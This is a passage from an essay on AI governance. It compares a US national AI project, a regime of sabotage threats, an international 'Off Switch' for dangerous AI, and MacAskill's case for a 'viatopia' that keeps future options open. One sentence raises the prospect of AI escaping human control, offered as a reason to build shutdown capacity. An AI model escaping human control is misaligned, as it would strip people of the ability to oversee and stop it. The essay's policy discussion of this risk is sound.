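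Under a US National Project, the government would take charge of AI development and race for control of the technology. This could make a later halt easier in some ways, because there would be fewer projects to stop, they would be better protected against theft, and the government would know more about its rivals. But American leaders would have to convince China that they had really stopped, after years of secrecy and an open attempt to win. They might also have to give up the power they had hoped to gain.

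The agenda includes the questions of who in such a project could order a change of course and what evidence would justify it. Congress would need to answer both before the project began, because once it was running, the officials with the best information would also have the most to lose from stopping.

Threat of Sabotage, which resembles MAIM, could develop into an agreement more naturally, because governments might have to cooperate to see enough of one another's projects. A party to an agreement could also return to threats if it caught another cheating. How soon governments started exchanging information would matter a great deal, because a successful attack on a data centre could end cooperation for years.

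The agenda's first stage is an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop dangerous AI anywhere in the world. Building one doesn't commit anyone to using it. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control might still want an Off Switch as a defence against terrorists or unauthorised use, so building one requires less agreement than a halt. Like any control on compute, though, an Off Switch would become less effective as algorithms improved. The agenda also lists "not a complete strategy" among the disadvantages of a halt, because a halt leaves later generations to decide how development should resume.

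One scenario can therefore be a step towards another if it builds what the next one needs without making the other parties unwilling to take part. A national project builds much of what is needed, but it tends to discourage the other parties from joining. An Off Switch meets both conditions, provided governments build it while there are still few frontier developers.

### Keeping options open

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more general reason to avoid irreversible steps. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that people shouldn't try to design a perfect society before superintelligence arrives, because past generations' utopias often look terrible to their descendants. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time won't be enough, because so many large problems would arrive together. People would need some way to decide which to address first, and they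 might choose quick benefits that do lasting damage.

MacAskill proposes aiming instead for viatopia, a state of society that puts people on course for an excellent future even though they don't yet know what it will be. He compares this to lost hikers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. The society should also encourage people to reflect on their values and keep a wide variety of futures possible.

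This doesn't settle which plan to choose, because Plan S would leave more time for reflection, while Plan A would produce more wealth and knowledge along the way. It does suggest judging every early step by whether people could still change their minds afterwards. A race to superintelligence does badly by this standard, since the winner might be able to decide the future for everyone else.

A world with many options also leaves open the option to defect. A country that keeps its chips, its researchers and the right to leave an agreement can use all three to build superintelligence secretly or by force. MacAskill partly addresses this by including in his list enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. But stability and openness are in tension. Strict penalties for leaving can hold an agreement together for fifty years, and by then they would bind many people who never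 had a say in it.

Governments can ease this conflict by keeping options that they can use together and removing those that one of them could use alone. Plan A's "continue" messages would work like the two keys to a bank safe, since in principle neither country could race for long without the other's consent. The two could still agree to go faster, slow down or stop. But each would have to trust its rival not to withhold the messages to win an unrelated dispute.
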